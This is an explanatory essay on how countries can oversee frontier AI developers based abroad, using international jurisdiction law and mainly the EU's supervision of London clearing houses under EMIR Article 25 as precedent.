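# How countries can oversee frontier AI developers based abroad

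## Why a regulator's power stops at the border

Frontier AI developers are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write software, answer questions and carry out long office tasks. Most of these companies are American or Chinese, but people and firms everywhere use their models, and a faulty or misused model could harm people anywhere. If a government in Nairobi, Ottawa or Brussels wants to know how a developer tests its models or what it did after an accident, it has to deal with a company whose staff, records and computers are under another country's law.

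Banks in one country depend on clearing houses and technology suppliers in another, so financial regulators have spent years developing legal tools for supervising firms that they cannot inspect at will. Their experience is the closest thing AI regulators have to a precedent.

### Making a rule and enforcing it

*Jurisdiction of States* (Oxman, 2007), an entry in an encyclopedia of public international law, distinguishes three kinds of jurisdiction: the power to make rules, the power to judge whether someone has broken them, and the power to impose the consequences by force. A state can make rules that apply far beyond its borders, but it has almost no power to enforce them there.

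The classic authority on where a state may apply and enforce its law is a case about a shipping accident. In August 1926 the French steamer Lotus collided on the high seas with a Turkish ship, the Boz-Kourt, which sank, killing eight people. The Lotus sailed on to Constantinople, where the Turkish authorities prosecuted the French officer of the watch. France objected, and the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of today's International Court of Justice, found for Turkey. In *The Case of the SS “Lotus”* (1927), the court held that a state "may not exercise its power in any form in the territory of another state" unless some rule permits it, but that a state may, on its own soil, apply its law to things that happened elsewhere. Turkey had a legal claim on the officer because people had died aboard a Turkish ship, and it could act on that claim because he was in Turkey.

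Serdy (2026) defends the judgment but concedes that almost all international lawyers now disapprove of it, and later treaties reversed its result for collisions at sea. Critics mainly object to the idea that states may do whatever international law does not prohibit. Serdy's narrower point, that more than one state can have jurisdiction over the same event, has found more support. In 2020 an arbitral tribunal found that India and Italy both had jurisdiction over the shooting of two Indian fishermen from an Italian ship.

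Under the effects doctrine, a state may regulate conduct abroad that does harm at home. Oxman notes that most of the controversy concerns economic effects, because business done in one state may affect many others, and that the same is true of speech. The internet has intensified the dispute. In 2000 a Paris court ordered Yahoo, an American company, to take steps to prevent the sale of Nazi merchandise through an auction service that ran on American servers, mainly for American users. A model that anyone can reach online has effects in every country with internet access, so on this reasoning almost any country can write rules for its developer.

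Enforcing those rules is harder. Suppose a country fines a Californian developer ten million euros for mishandling its citizens' data, and the developer has no office, employee or bank account there. The fine is valid under that country's law, but its officials cannot act as a government in California without American consent. An American court is unlikely to collect the money for them because, as Oxman observes, courts rarely apply the administrative, criminal or tax laws of other states. The fine stays unpaid until the developer acquires something in the country that it doesn't want to lose. The developer's own government may also resist enforcement. In response to American efforts to apply antitrust, securities and export rules abroad, some states have passed blocking statutes, which forbid their nationals to help enforce foreign laws. Others let a company that has paid under an overreaching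 foreign judgment recover the money at home.

Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer apply the distinction to AI in *Global AI Governance—Part 1*. They write that a small state usually cannot reach the people responsible for a breach or the offender's assets, but it can reach deployers, the organisations that use an AI model or system in their own work, such as a local bank, hospital or software firm. In *Global AI Governance—Part 2* (2024), they argue that this gives "deployer states" more power than they seem to have. Deployers are numerous and compete with one another, so no single one can wear the regulator down as the big online platforms have, and firms that obey the rules have a reason to want their rivals to obey them too.

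The argument is sound but incomplete. The paper acknowledges that deployers cannot mitigate every risk, and the risks beyond their control are extensive. A hospital can control how its doctors use a model, but it cannot inspect the model's training or learn that the developer found a dangerous ability and did not disclose it. When a person uses the developer's own app, there is no local deployer to mitigate any of the risks.

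### Home and host

In regulators' terms, the home jurisdiction is the country where a provider is established and where its main staff, records and computers are under local law. The host jurisdiction is the country or bloc where people use the foreign provider's service or feel its effects. One country can be both. The Bank of England (2026), in its annual report on supervising market infrastructure, describes itself as "home authority" for British firms that matter abroad and "host authority" for foreign firms that provide critical services in Britain. A home supervisor can enter the provider's premises, while a host supervisor has to rely on the law in its own territory or on negotiation.

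Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that advanced model development and large-scale computing power are concentrated in a small number of countries. The Next Web (2026) reports that American companies produced 50 notable models in 2025 and Chinese companies produced 30, twice China's figure for the year before. France, Britain and the United Arab Emirates also have some capable models.

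Most frontier AI developers are based in the United States or China. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes the American frontier as largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with xAI, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia also building models. In China, dozens of companies build models, among them Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Z.ai and the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI. Many of the Chinese companies publish open-weight models, which anyone may download. The Chinese companies are not far behind the American ones. When Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026, the independent tester Artificial Analysis scored it at 55 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*), two points above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon and three below Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

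A host that wants an understanding with each leading American developer has to talk to three or four companies, but the list of leading Chinese developers keeps changing. Gul's most unusual example is Meituan, a food-delivery company that entered the field in June 2026. By the end of that month, it had one of the three most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where programmers buy access to models. A supervisor who listed the important foreign developers in May would have left Meituan out.

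### What a clearing house does

When two banks enter a ten-year contract, each takes the risk that the other will fail before it ends. A clearing house removes that risk by standing between them. The Bank of England's *Supervision of financial market infrastructures 2016* describes it as the "buyer to every seller, and seller to every buyer". Each bank then has a contract only with the clearing house, which takes collateral from both, along with contributions to a common default fund. If one bank collapses, the clearing house still pays the other, and it has to hedge the failed bank's positions and auction them to the surviving members. Such a firm is more precisely called a central counterparty. Banque de France's *Central Counterparties* (2023) reserves "clearing house" for the older kind of institution that only nets payments, but people commonly use the term for both, and the disputes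 over London's clearing houses concern central counterparties.

A clearing house makes each trade safer by gathering the risk in one place, but the members who share that risk come from many countries. If the collateral and the default fund run out, the losses can fall on foreign banks that had no dealings with the one that failed. The same large banks also belong to several clearing houses at once. In November 2025, 38 clearing houses around the world rehearsed the default of a single imaginary member. The Bank of England's *2025 CCP Global International Default Simulation* (2026) reports that some firms with several memberships struggled to meet all their duties at the same time. The exercise probably makes the system look safer than it is, because the banks had far more time to prepare than they would in a real collapse and most clearing houses used ordinary market prices.

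Governments chose this dependence when the leaders of the G20 agreed in 2009, after the financial crisis, that all standardised derivatives traded outside exchanges should go through clearing houses, also called central counterparties. In *Derivatives Markets and Central Counterparties*, the Financial Stability Board, through which the G20 countries coordinate financial rules, now lists 14 clearing houses as systemically important in more than one jurisdiction. Six are in the European Union, three in the United States, two in Britain, and one each in Australia, Hong Kong and Switzerland. For every other country whose banks use them, the supervisor best placed to see trouble coming is foreign.

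### Three routes by which a model reaches a country

A clearing house has a few hundred members at most, and a host country can tell its own banks not to join. AI models cross borders more easily, by at least three routes, and each route leaves the host country something different to regulate.

The simplest way to supply a model to another country is over the internet. The model stays on computers that the developer controls, usually abroad, and customers send requests and receive answers through an app or a programming interface (API). Willison, a programmer, tried Kimi K3.1 Pro this way on the day it came out, at a list price of two dollars per million tokens (fragments of words) sent in and ten dollars per million sent back. The developer sees the traffic, can repair a fault for every user at once, and can cut off a customer or a whole country. The host country can tell network operators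 to block the service, tell app shops to remove it, or forbid its own firms to pay for it, but most of these measures are all or nothing.

A model can also arrive through a cloud company, such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google, which rents out computing power. The cloud company runs the model in its own data centres and sells access to it. This suits a regulator better, because the cloud company often has a subsidiary, data centres and large contracts in the host country, and so has assets to lose there. It can also produce contracts, usage records and plans for an interruption in service. But unless it is also the developer, as Google can be, it can say little about how the model was trained. It is also subject to its own home government, and the developer may still be able to end the supply.

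Some developers also let users download a model's weights, the billions or trillions of numbers in which training has stored what the model can do. People's Daily Online's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) explains that users can then run the model on their own servers and adapt it to their own tasks. Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) cites figures from Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing models, showing that Chinese models made up 41 per cent of its downloads over the previous year. Both outlets belong to the Chinese state and are promoting the trend, but the download share is Hugging Face's own figure.

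Once someone in the host country has the weights, neither the developer nor its home government can take them back. That protects the host against a sudden withdrawal of service, but the developer has no record of what users do with the copy and cannot remotely fix it. Caputo, Belfield and colleagues (2024) note in *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill* that harm from an open model is also harder to attribute legally to the company that released it. They suggest drawing such developers in with free safety evaluations and certificates, which the developers could decline.

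The host country still has authority over whoever runs the copy. For the largest models, that may be a manageable number of firms. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1.4 terabytes of memory even when compressed to half a byte each. Running it requires a rack of specialised machines, whose owner a regulator can find. Small models run on a laptop, so a regulator has little chance of finding everyone who uses them. Some development also takes place in the host country when a foreign model is adapted there. AI Singapore, a national programme, built a model for South-East Asian languages on top of Alibaba's Qwen, and that part of the work was within reach of Singaporean law.

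A model can reach a country by more than one route within weeks. Moonshot first sold Kimi K3.1 Pro over the internet and promised to release the weights in early November. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that they were on Hugging Face by 5 November. A country that had blocked Moonshot's online service on launch day would have kept the model out for about two weeks.

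### Four tools and three questions

Financial regulators have relied mainly on four tools. An equivalence decision is the host country's formal finding that a foreign country's rules and supervision achieve the same results as its own. Recognition lets one named foreign firm serve the host's market, with the host relying wholly or partly on the home supervisor. A location policy requires an activity above a certain importance to take place inside the host's territory. Hacker and colleagues mention a version for AI that would require some or all of a model's supply chain to be in the country. A cooperation agreement is a written, usually non-binding arrangement between supervisors on sharing information, warnings and inspections.

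All but the location policy depend on trusting another country's supervisor. The Bank of England calls its practice "informed reliance" and sets two conditions for it. The home country's rules and supervision must deliver broadly similar outcomes to Britain's, and cooperation must be close enough given the firm's importance. Caputo and colleagues recommend much the same approach for AI, with Britain accepting credible assurances from foreign authorities where it can and keeping the power to act directly in an emergency. This requires a home authority able to give such assurances, and AI law in the home countries is still developing.

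Three questions help compare cases as different as a London clearing house and a Californian AI company. The first is what the host wanted, such as information, a say in the rules, the physical transfer of a business, or a promise that the service would continue. The second is what the host could withhold, such as access to its customers, a licence, a government contract or the cooperation of its own banks, and how much it would have hurt itself by doing so. The third is what the host got, judged by what the foreign firm or its home supervisor went on to do, since a host can hold a right of inspection for years without ever managing to carry one out.

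## The European Union and London's clearing houses

Until the end of 2020, London's clearing houses operated under European Union law, and the Bank of England supervised them. When Britain's withdrawal from the EU took full effect, they became foreign firms under EU law, though their staff and customers stayed the same. One of them, LCH Ltd, cleared most interest-rate contracts in euros, so the EU was now the host jurisdiction for a service its own banks used every day.

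The EU already had rules for clearing houses in "third countries", meaning countries outside the Union, in Article 25 of the European Market Infrastructure Regulation of 2012 (EMIR). It rewrote them in 2019 so that its own regulator could directly supervise the most important foreign clearing houses. Article 25 now combines an equivalence decision, recognition and a cooperation agreement, with a location policy as a fallback. Few host jurisdictions have gone further in supervising firms abroad.

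### From a country's rules to a firm's recognition

Under Article 25, a clearing house outside the Union may serve banks and trading venues in the Union only if the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's financial markets regulator, has recognised it. The text in force has seventeen further articles on supervision, fines and withdrawal of recognition (EUR-Lex, 2025).

The European Commission, the EU's executive, first assesses the clearing house's home country. It has to find that clearing houses there must obey binding rules equivalent to EMIR's, and that the home authorities supervise them and enforce those rules effectively. It also has to find that the country has a comparable system for recognising foreign clearing houses. An amendment in 2024 lets the Commission waive this reciprocity test when that is in the Union's interest.

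In its most recent equivalence decision on Britain, *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/215* (2025), the European Commission asks whether British clearing houses expose EU members to more risk than an EU house could. The Commission can attach conditions to such decisions, and it reserved the right to amend, suspend or revoke this one at any time.

Each clearing house also needs its own recognition from ESMA. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2020/1302* (2020) sets the application fee at €50,000. A house may apply before the Commission has ruled on its country, but ESMA cannot recognise it until the Commission has done so. ESMA has 30 working days to check that the application is complete. It consults, among others, the supervisors of the EU banks that contribute the most to the house's default fund and the central banks that issue the EU currencies in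 which the house clears. ESMA must grant or refuse recognition, with reasons, within 180 working days of receiving a complete application.

Recognition has other conditions besides the equivalence decision. The clearing house must be authorised and effectively supervised in its home country, ESMA must have a cooperation arrangement with the home supervisor, and the country must not be on the EU's list of those with seriously deficient controls on money laundering. ESMA reviews each recognition at least every five years, and sooner if the house wants to expand or reduce its business in the Union.

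A clearing house that poses little risk to the Union is in Tier 1 and follows its home rules. ESMA supervises it mostly by exchanging information with the home supervisor, normally once a year. ESMA can also ask the house questions, but it has no power to inspect it.

### The 2019 reform and the two tiers

Before 2019, every recognised foreign clearing house could rely on its home country's rules. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2019/2099* (2019), usually known as EMIR 2.2, kept that arrangement for Tier 1 clearing houses and created Tier 2 for those that are, or are likely to become, systemically important to the Union. The law firm A&O Shearman linked the change to Brexit in *European Commission publishes draft delegated regulation* (2020), noting that three of the largest European clearing houses were in Britain.

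ESMA decides the tier after consulting the central banks and the European Systemic Risk Board, the EU body that watches for threats to the whole financial system. It considers the size and complexity of the house's business, the damage its failure would do, who its members are, whether they could clear elsewhere, and how closely the house is tied to other financial institutions. These criteria leave a lot to judgement, so the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2020/1303* (2020) added numerical thresholds. A house can be in Tier 2 only if it meets at least one of them:

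- more than €1,000 billion of open positions in securities or exchange-traded derivatives in EU currencies, at the year's peak;
- more than €1,000 billion of notional value outstanding in privately traded derivatives in EU currencies, also at the peak (notional value is the face amount on which a contract's payments are calculated);
- more than €25 billion in collateral and default-fund contributions from EU members, averaged over two years;
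- more than €3 billion that EU firms have committed to pay if the two largest members fail in extreme conditions.

Meeting one threshold does not automatically put a clearing house in Tier 2, but each one it meets makes that more likely. All four measure the Union's exposure, so a very large house with little European business stays in Tier 1. The €1 trillion threshold for privately traded derivatives is low for a house at the centre of the market. The Commission put the notional value of such contracts worldwide at about €603 trillion at the end of 2023, with more than 30 per cent of it, or over €180 trillion, in euros or other EU currencies.

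A Tier 2 clearing house must itself meet the main EU requirements, which cover capital, governance, collateral, default funds and links with other clearing houses. ESMA continuously supervises its compliance and can test its resilience to a market shock.

The central bank that issues a contract's currency also has powers over the clearing house. For contracts in euros, that is the European Central Bank, which may require a Tier 2 house to supply information, help with stress tests and open an overnight deposit account. In exceptional conditions, it may impose temporary requirements on collateral or liquidity for up to six months, renewable once. The bank can therefore set conditions for a firm in London, although the sanction for disobeying is the loss of recognition.

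The clearing houses also pay for this supervision. A Tier 2 house pays a further €360,000 when it is recognised, and the Tier 2 houses together cover ESMA's yearly cost of supervising them. A house with clearing revenue of €600 million or more pays 1.2 times the share of a smaller one. The Tier 1 houses split a separate bill equally. A host country can therefore fund its supervision of foreign firms by charging those firms instead of its own taxpayers.

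### The consent and the legal opinion

ESMA may not recognise a Tier 2 house until the house has provided two documents. The first is a written statement, signed by its legal representative, giving the house's "unconditional consent" to hand over any documents, records, information and data within three working days after ESMA serves a request, and to allow ESMA into any of its business premises.

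"Any" premises includes offices that have nothing to do with European customers. The duty to produce documents covers everything the house holds when ESMA serves the request, so the house would still have to produce a file it deleted afterwards. The deadline of three working days also leaves little time for the house's lawyers to contest the request or for its home government to object.

The second document is a reasoned opinion from an independent legal expert, who must confirm that the consent is "valid and enforceable under the relevant applicable laws". Otherwise, a firm could sign a promise that its home law forbids it to keep. Secrecy rules or a blocking statute may bar it from releasing customers' records, for example, and ESMA might discover this only when its inspectors arrived. The firm therefore has to look for such obstacles beforehand, at its own expense, while it is still seeking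 recognition from ESMA.

A legal opinion is only one lawyer's reading of the law, and the home country's parliament can later change that law. A Tier 2 clearing house must therefore confirm at least once a year that its consent, its compliance with the EU requirements and the procedures behind them are still in place. If it does not, ESMA treats it as no longer meeting the conditions for recognition and begins the procedure for withdrawing recognition.

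LCH Ltd and ICE Clear Europe both hold Tier 2 recognition, so both have given this consent and supplied the opinion. No British court or minister ordered them to. The EU got their consent because the firms needed its permission to do business there, and a host country could ask the same of any foreign company that needs a licence to serve its market.

A company's promise does not bind its government, however, and only the government can let foreign officials use their powers on its territory. Article 25 also requires ESMA's cooperation arrangement with the home supervisor to include the home authorities' agreement to investigations and on-site inspections. ESMA's staff have no power to force entry in London, but if someone obstructs an inspection, ESMA can ask the home authority for help, including from the police.

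The inspectors' powers are otherwise close to those of a home supervisor. They can examine and copy records, summon staff to explain them, request telephone and data-traffic records, and seal offices and books for as long as the inspection requires. They can arrive without warning the house if ESMA has first informed the home supervisor, whose officials may attend. They can also visit the outside suppliers that run parts of the house's operations. Legally privileged documents are exempt.

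### Fines and the loss of recognition

ESMA can fine a house that breaks the rules up to 10 per cent of its annual turnover, or twice the profit gained or loss avoided. Aggravating factors can raise this basic fine to as much as 20 per cent of turnover, though a fine must always be at least as large as any financial benefit from the breach. To make a house stop a breach, produce records or admit inspectors, ESMA can also charge it 3 per cent of average daily turnover for each day of delay, for up to six months before reviewing the measure. For a house with a turnover of €500 million, the basic fine could be €50 million and the daily charge would be about €41,000, or roughly €7.5 million over six months. A large house could afford the daily charge for a while if it had a strong reason not to open its files.

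ESMA could have difficulty collecting the money. If a clearing house refused to pay, the civil procedure of the country where ESMA sought the money would apply. For a London house with no assets in the Union, that country would be Britain. The cooperation arrangement must include ways for the home authorities to help enforce ESMA's decisions, but ESMA still depends on those authorities.

ESMA can withdraw a clearing house's recognition without help from anyone abroad. It can do so if the application contained false statements, or if the clearing house has failed to correct serious and systematic breaches. It must do so if the home supervisor's failure to cooperate prevents ESMA from doing its job. The clearing house then loses its customers because of its regulator's conduct, so it has a strong reason to press the regulator to cooperate.

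Withdrawing a clearing house's recognition is a slow sanction, though. ESMA may allow the house up to a year to correct serious breaches, then give the market up to two more years to adapt before the withdrawal takes effect. It can limit the withdrawal to one service or one type of contract. The delays exist because an abrupt withdrawal would hurt the EU banks whose trades the house clears.

### Comparable compliance

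Obeying two sets of rules can be expensive, and sometimes impossible, so a Tier 2 house can ask ESMA to treat its compliance with home rules as compliance with some or all of the EU rules. This arrangement, called comparable compliance, covers only the firm that asks and the requirements it asks about, whereas an equivalence decision covers a whole country.

The clearing house submits a reasoned request that identifies the EU requirements and explains why obeying its home country's rules satisfies them. Under *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2020/1304*, ESMA has 90 working days to decide after receiving a complete request. If ESMA refuses, the clearing house cannot ask again about the same requirement unless the home country's rules, or the way it complies with them, have changed.

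The rules on boards show how much latitude the comparable compliance test allows. EMIR requires at least a third of a clearing house's board members, and no fewer than two, to be independent. A foreign house asking for comparable compliance needs only "a sufficient number of independent members" with clear roles. A ten-person board with three independent members would break the EU rule but might still pass the test. Other requirements, such as keeping records for ten years and having initial capital of at least €7.5 million, carry over almost unchanged.

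A Tier 2 clearing house can be excused from an EU rule if it proves that it cannot obey the rule without breaking a mandatory home rule. It must also show that the home rules achieve the same objectives and that it obeys them. Without this exception, it could have to give up either its home licence or its European customers.

Comparable compliance changes how a clearing house proves that it meets EU requirements, but ESMA can still request documents, inspect the house and fine it. The house must report changes in its home rules and its own procedures, and ESMA can withdraw comparable compliance if the house stops meeting the conditions and does not fix the problem. Refusing comparable compliance on the core requirements would raise doubts about the Commission's finding that the home country's rules are equivalent, so before it refuses, ESMA must check its understanding with the home supervisor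 and inform the Commission.

### Three temporary decisions for London

ESMA placed LCH Ltd and ICE Clear Europe in Tier 2, and LME Clear, which serves the London Metal Exchange, in Tier 1. All three depended on the Commission finding Britain's rules equivalent. The Commission did so three times, each time with an expiry date, and ESMA set its own decisions to expire on the same dates. The ESMA dates in the table come from Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA extends UK CCPs recognition decisions* (2022) and Societe Generale's *EMIR* (2025).

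| Commission's equivalence decision | ESMA's decision on the three houses | Expiry |
|---|---|---|
| 21 September 2020 | 25 September 2020 | 30 June 2022 |
| 8 February 2022 | 25 March 2022 | 30 June 2025 |
| 30 January 2025 | 17 March 2025 | 30 June 2028 |

The Commission never based the time limits on a fault in British rules. Britain had copied EMIR into its own law when it left, and the Bank of England was still the supervisor, so both the rules and the supervision were easy to accept. Reciprocity was more doubtful, because Britain's temporary regime for foreign clearing houses suspended key parts of EMIR and gave the Bank wide discretion to withdraw recognition. The Commission complained of legal uncertainty, which could have been a reason to refuse, but treated the reciprocity condition as fulfilled "at this point in time".

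The Commission's stated reasons concerned the EU's dependence on London's clearing houses. In 2020 it wanted to prevent an abrupt disruption of clearing for EU banks. In 2021 it set up a working group with the European Central Bank and other EU authorities to study moving contracts from London to the Union. The group's discussions showed that building enough capacity in the EU would take several years and a mixture of measures, so the Commission moved the June 2022 deadline back by three years. It extended the deadline again in 2025, partly to let a new rule take effect that requires larger EU firms to clear some of their trades at EU houses, and partly to give itself and ESMA time to measure the results.

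In December 2021, ESMA published a report on the risks of relying on London. According to the Council of the EU's summary in the text of a later reform, the report found some London services so important that existing arrangements could not contain the risk to the Union's financial stability. Such a finding can lead ESMA to propose refusing recognition to a particular service. But within about two months, the Commission extended equivalence for another three years, evidently because it thought that ending this dangerous dependence suddenly would be worse.

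ESMA reviewed two of the three recognitions in 2025 and announced on 16 December that LCH Ltd would stay in Tier 2 and LME Clear in Tier 1, both until 30 June 2028 (ESMA, 2025). It had reviewed and confirmed ICE Clear Europe's position in 2023.

The 2025 decision covers only clearing houses that were established and authorised in Britain on 31 December 2020. Britain has since authorised a fourth, ClearToken (Asset Servicing Times, *ClearToken CCP granted CCP authorisation by BoE under EMIR*). ClearToken has the same supervisor and follows the same national rules as the other three, but ESMA cannot recognise it under this decision. The Commission kept access open only for the firms on which EU banks already depended.

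### What refusal would cost each side

EU banks may clear only at houses that EU authorities have authorised or ESMA has recognised. If recognition of London's clearing houses ended, LCH could no longer serve its EU members. The EU would only have to enforce the law on its own banks, without sending an official to Britain or collecting a fine there.

Those banks, however, depend on LCH. According to the Commission's 2025 decision, a single British clearing house handles more than 90 per cent of the clearing of privately traded interest-rate derivatives in euros. *Rates derivatives CCP shares show mixed Q2 dynamics* (2026), from the market-data company Clarus, gives LCH 87.6 per cent of cleared euro swap volume in the second quarter of 2026 and its German rival, Eurex, 12.4 per cent. LCH's share was 93.3 per cent without forward rate agreements, which firms use mainly to manage the dates on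 which their rates reset. That is probably the better measure of where banks put their real interest-rate risk. ICE held 92.5 per cent of futures on short-term euro rates.

LCH cleared €41.2 trillion of the €43.6 trillion in euro overnight swaps in the first quarter of 2026, according to Clarus' *Q1 2026 cleared rates swap volumes and CCP share* (2026). ESMA's *Preliminary Assessment of the Effectiveness of the Active Account Requirement* (2026) counts about 2,000 EU firms active in the interest-rate products that the EU most wants cleared within its borders.

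A forced move would cost those firms money because offsetting contracts cancel out only inside the same clearing house. Suppose a French bank pays a fixed rate on €1 billion of ten-year swaps and receives a fixed rate on €950 million of similar ones, all at LCH. It needs collateral for a net position of only €50 million. If the second group had to move to Frankfurt, the bank would have to post collateral on both the €1 billion in London and the €950 million in Frankfurt. Its American and Asian competitors could leave all their swaps at LCH.

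LCH also argues that making EU firms leave London would confine them to a much smaller market, where prices are likely to be worse. Its data show that only a quarter of euro swap transactions have an EU firm on at least one side, according to *EU firms run the most euro swap risk*, an article in Risk.net. Matthias Graulich of Eurex Clearing replies that this figure misses the point because it counts trades, and EU firms carry a larger share of the risk than of the trades. Eurex would gain from a forced move and LCH would lose, so neither is neutral, but their claims could both be true.

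If, as LCH's figure suggests, three-quarters of its euro swap trades involve no EU firm, LCH would lose at most about a quarter of those trades if the EU refused recognition, though EU members also clear other currencies there. That would be a serious loss, but LCH would survive it, while the EU banks would have to rebuild their positions elsewhere. The EU's threat was strong enough to get LCH to sign a consent form, which was a small burden, but it was much weaker as a means of making the business move.

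### The argument over the time limits

About six weeks before the January 2025 decision, Europe's financial associations jointly asked for another extension, and the securities industry wanted the time limit removed, according to PostTrade 360. The European Association of CCP Clearing Houses, whose members include both EU and British houses, welcomed the three-year extension, saying that it strengthened legal certainty and avoided splitting risk between markets. The Bank of England also welcomed it.

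The European Parliament's economic committee was more sceptical, complaining that it had only "a few days" to examine the proposal and warning that the extension could weaken firms' efforts to reduce their exposure to London and delay the effect of the new clearing rule. Maria Luís Albuquerque, the commissioner for financial services, defended the decision as a way to avoid short-term risks while the EU continued to reduce its "over-reliance" on British clearing houses.

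The committee had a reasonable point, since a bank that has seen the Commission extend the deadline in 2022 and again in 2025 has little reason to spend money preparing for 2028. But a permanent decision would have removed what little pressure remained. The Commission can revoke the decision whenever it likes, so the expiry date gives it no new legal power, but it does mean that access ends unless the Commission acts. British officials and London firms therefore have to persuade Brussels to renew access every few years, which gives the EU, as host, a better bargaining position than if it had to take the blame for a withdrawal.

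Britain has a similar hold over EU clearing houses. Its version of Article 25 (*Recognition of a third-country CCP*, on legislation.gov.uk) gives the Bank of England ESMA's role and lets the Treasury make equivalence decisions. A foreign clearing house in Britain's Tier 2 gives almost the same consent as under the EU rules, except that the Bank sets the time limit in each request. Britain has granted EU clearing houses temporary and conditional equivalence, so each side is home to its own clearing houses and host to the other's, and a refusal by one could lead the other to refuse too.

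The next decision may be harder for the Commission because the British rules are about to change. The Commission's 2025 approval was based on Britain having copied EMIR, but the Bank of England is now writing its own rulebook for clearing houses. Wraight (2026), in *Bank of England eases CCP capital and margin plans*, reports that the near-final version, from November 2026, softens the Bank's earlier plans, including its plan for a second slice of a clearing house's own capital to help cover losses. The Bank expects to publish final rules in 2027, with a deadline of 1 April 2028.

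In the 2025 decision, the Commission warned that equivalence would last only if changes to British rules did not endanger the Union's financial stability or give British houses an unfair advantage over EU ones. The second test concerns competition more than safety, and lower capital requirements in London could fail it even if the houses stayed sound. The British deadline falls three months before equivalence expires, so the Commission will have to decide on renewal with little evidence of how the new rules work.

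## The attempt to move euro clearing out of London

The Commission has kept renewing access for London's clearing houses because EU banks could not do without them. European authorities had been trying to end that dependence since 2011, when Britain was still in the EU but outside the euro area.

### The 2011 policy and the court case

On 5 July 2011, the European Central Bank (ECB) published a location policy for clearing houses on its website. It covered any clearing house with an average daily net credit exposure of more than €5 billion in one of the main categories of euro product. Such a house would have to be incorporated in the euro area, and its managers would have to control all its core functions from there, so a registered office in Frankfurt would not have been enough for a house still run from London.

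The EU's General Court later summarised the ECB's reasons in a press release, which Wired-Gov reprinted as *General Court annuls the Eurosystem Oversight Policy Framework* (2015). The ECB reasoned that clearing houses concentrate credit and liquidity risk, so trouble at one outside the euro area could spread to payment systems inside it, and that the euro area's central banks had no direct influence over clearing houses elsewhere. The ECB also wanted to simplify emergency lending, according to Central Banking's *Court rules against ECB in CCP case*. A clearing house that must pay out euros on the day a large member fails may need to borrow them from a central bank, and only the euro area's central banks can create euros.

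In a statement in Hansard (2011), the official record of Parliament, the British government said that the policy broke single market rules, discriminated by nationality and would split financial markets by currency zone. Britain also objected out of self-interest, because several clearing houses had set up there to serve customers in many currencies. They would have had to split up if every currency area had adopted the ECB's rule. Britain sued, with Sweden's support.

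On 4 March 2015, the General Court annulled the location requirement because the ECB had no power to impose it. Article 22 of the ECB's statute lets it make regulations for "clearing and payment systems". The ECB read those words as covering clearing houses, but the court held that they covered only payment systems that include a clearing stage. Telling a clearing house where to incorporate went beyond oversight and amounted to regulating it. The court also rejected the argument that the ECB's treaty task of promoting the smooth operation of payment systems implied a power over clearing houses. It said that if the ECB thought it needed that power, it should ask the EU's legislators to amend the statute.

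The ECB had never published the policy in the EU's official journal, but the court treated it as binding and so allowed Britain to challenge it. A regulator therefore cannot avoid court review by labelling a location rule as guidance. The court did not decide whether such a rule would break the EU's law on free movement, as *The ECB's "location policy" for central counterparties* (2016) also notes. An authority with the right powers could still try to impose a location rule.

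The ECB removed the policy from its framework, and Britain withdrew its remaining cases. The ECB and the Bank of England agreed to cooperate more closely. A&O Shearman reported that they also agreed to widen their standing swap line, through which they lend each other currency, to support clearing houses on both sides. If a London clearing house ran short of euros, the Bank of England could now get them from the ECB. This dealt with the worry about emergency lending without requiring any firm to move.

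The ECB still wanted powers of its own. In June 2017, three months after Britain gave notice that it was leaving the Union, the bank formally asked the legislators to add clearing houses to Article 22. It withdrew the request in March 2019 because the text negotiated with the Parliament and the Council no longer met its aims.

### A power to refuse one service

The 2019 reform of EMIR instead lets ESMA conclude, under Article 25(2c), that a Tier 2 clearing house or one of its services is of such "substantial systemic importance" that recognition should not cover it, even if the clearing house obeys every EU rule. As a last resort, the Commission may then decide that the clearing house can offer that service to EU clearing members only after obtaining full EU authorisation. Only clearing houses established in the EU can get this authorisation, so the decision in effect requires the service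 to be provided from an EU-based clearing house.

EU legislators avoided the ECB's mistake by writing the power into EMIR. They replaced the fixed €5 billion trigger with a case-by-case assessment, in which ESMA must weigh the costs and benefits of refusal. Britain's 2011 objections no longer had the same legal force when ESMA first used the procedure, because Britain had by then left the single market.

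ESMA (2021) reported on 17 December 2021 that three services were substantially systemic: LCH's SwapClear, for interest-rate contracts in euros and Polish zloty, and ICE Clear Europe's services for credit default swaps (insurance against a borrower's default) in euros and short-term interest-rate contracts in euros.

ESMA's main fear was that London would make decisions in a crisis that hurt the Union. A clearing house under strain can demand more collateral or assign a lower value to the government bonds its members pledge, and either step could set off forced sales of EU governments' debt. If the clearing house was failing, the Bank of England would take charge. ESMA worried that the Bank might cancel contracts in one of the smaller EU currencies, reasoning that LCH could survive more easily without them than without dollar or euro contracts. EU authorities would have no formal power to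 stop it. Their agreements with the Bank promised information and consultation but were not legally binding. ESMA conceded that the Bank would have some reason to consider EU interests, because many of the clearing house's members are European and London's reputation depends heavily on fair treatment.

Moving euro clearing to the EU would have given a national supervisor there direct powers over it. ESMA also found that EU firms' positions in euro swaps roughly balanced, with insurers and pension funds on one side and banks that clear as clients on the other, so a market of only EU firms could have worked.

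The costs were larger and more certain. Firms post less collateral at LCH because gains in one currency can offset losses in another. They would lose much of that saving if they had to clear their euro swaps elsewhere. ESMA estimated the extra collateral on the deliberately harsh assumption that firms would have to clear every currency separately.

| EU firms | Increase in collateral at LCH | Amount |
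|---|---|---|
| Clearing members | up to 53.7% | €10.6 billion |
| Investment funds | 39% | €1.94 billion |
| Banks that clear as clients | 6.8% | about €600 million |
| Insurers | 5.9% | €364 million |
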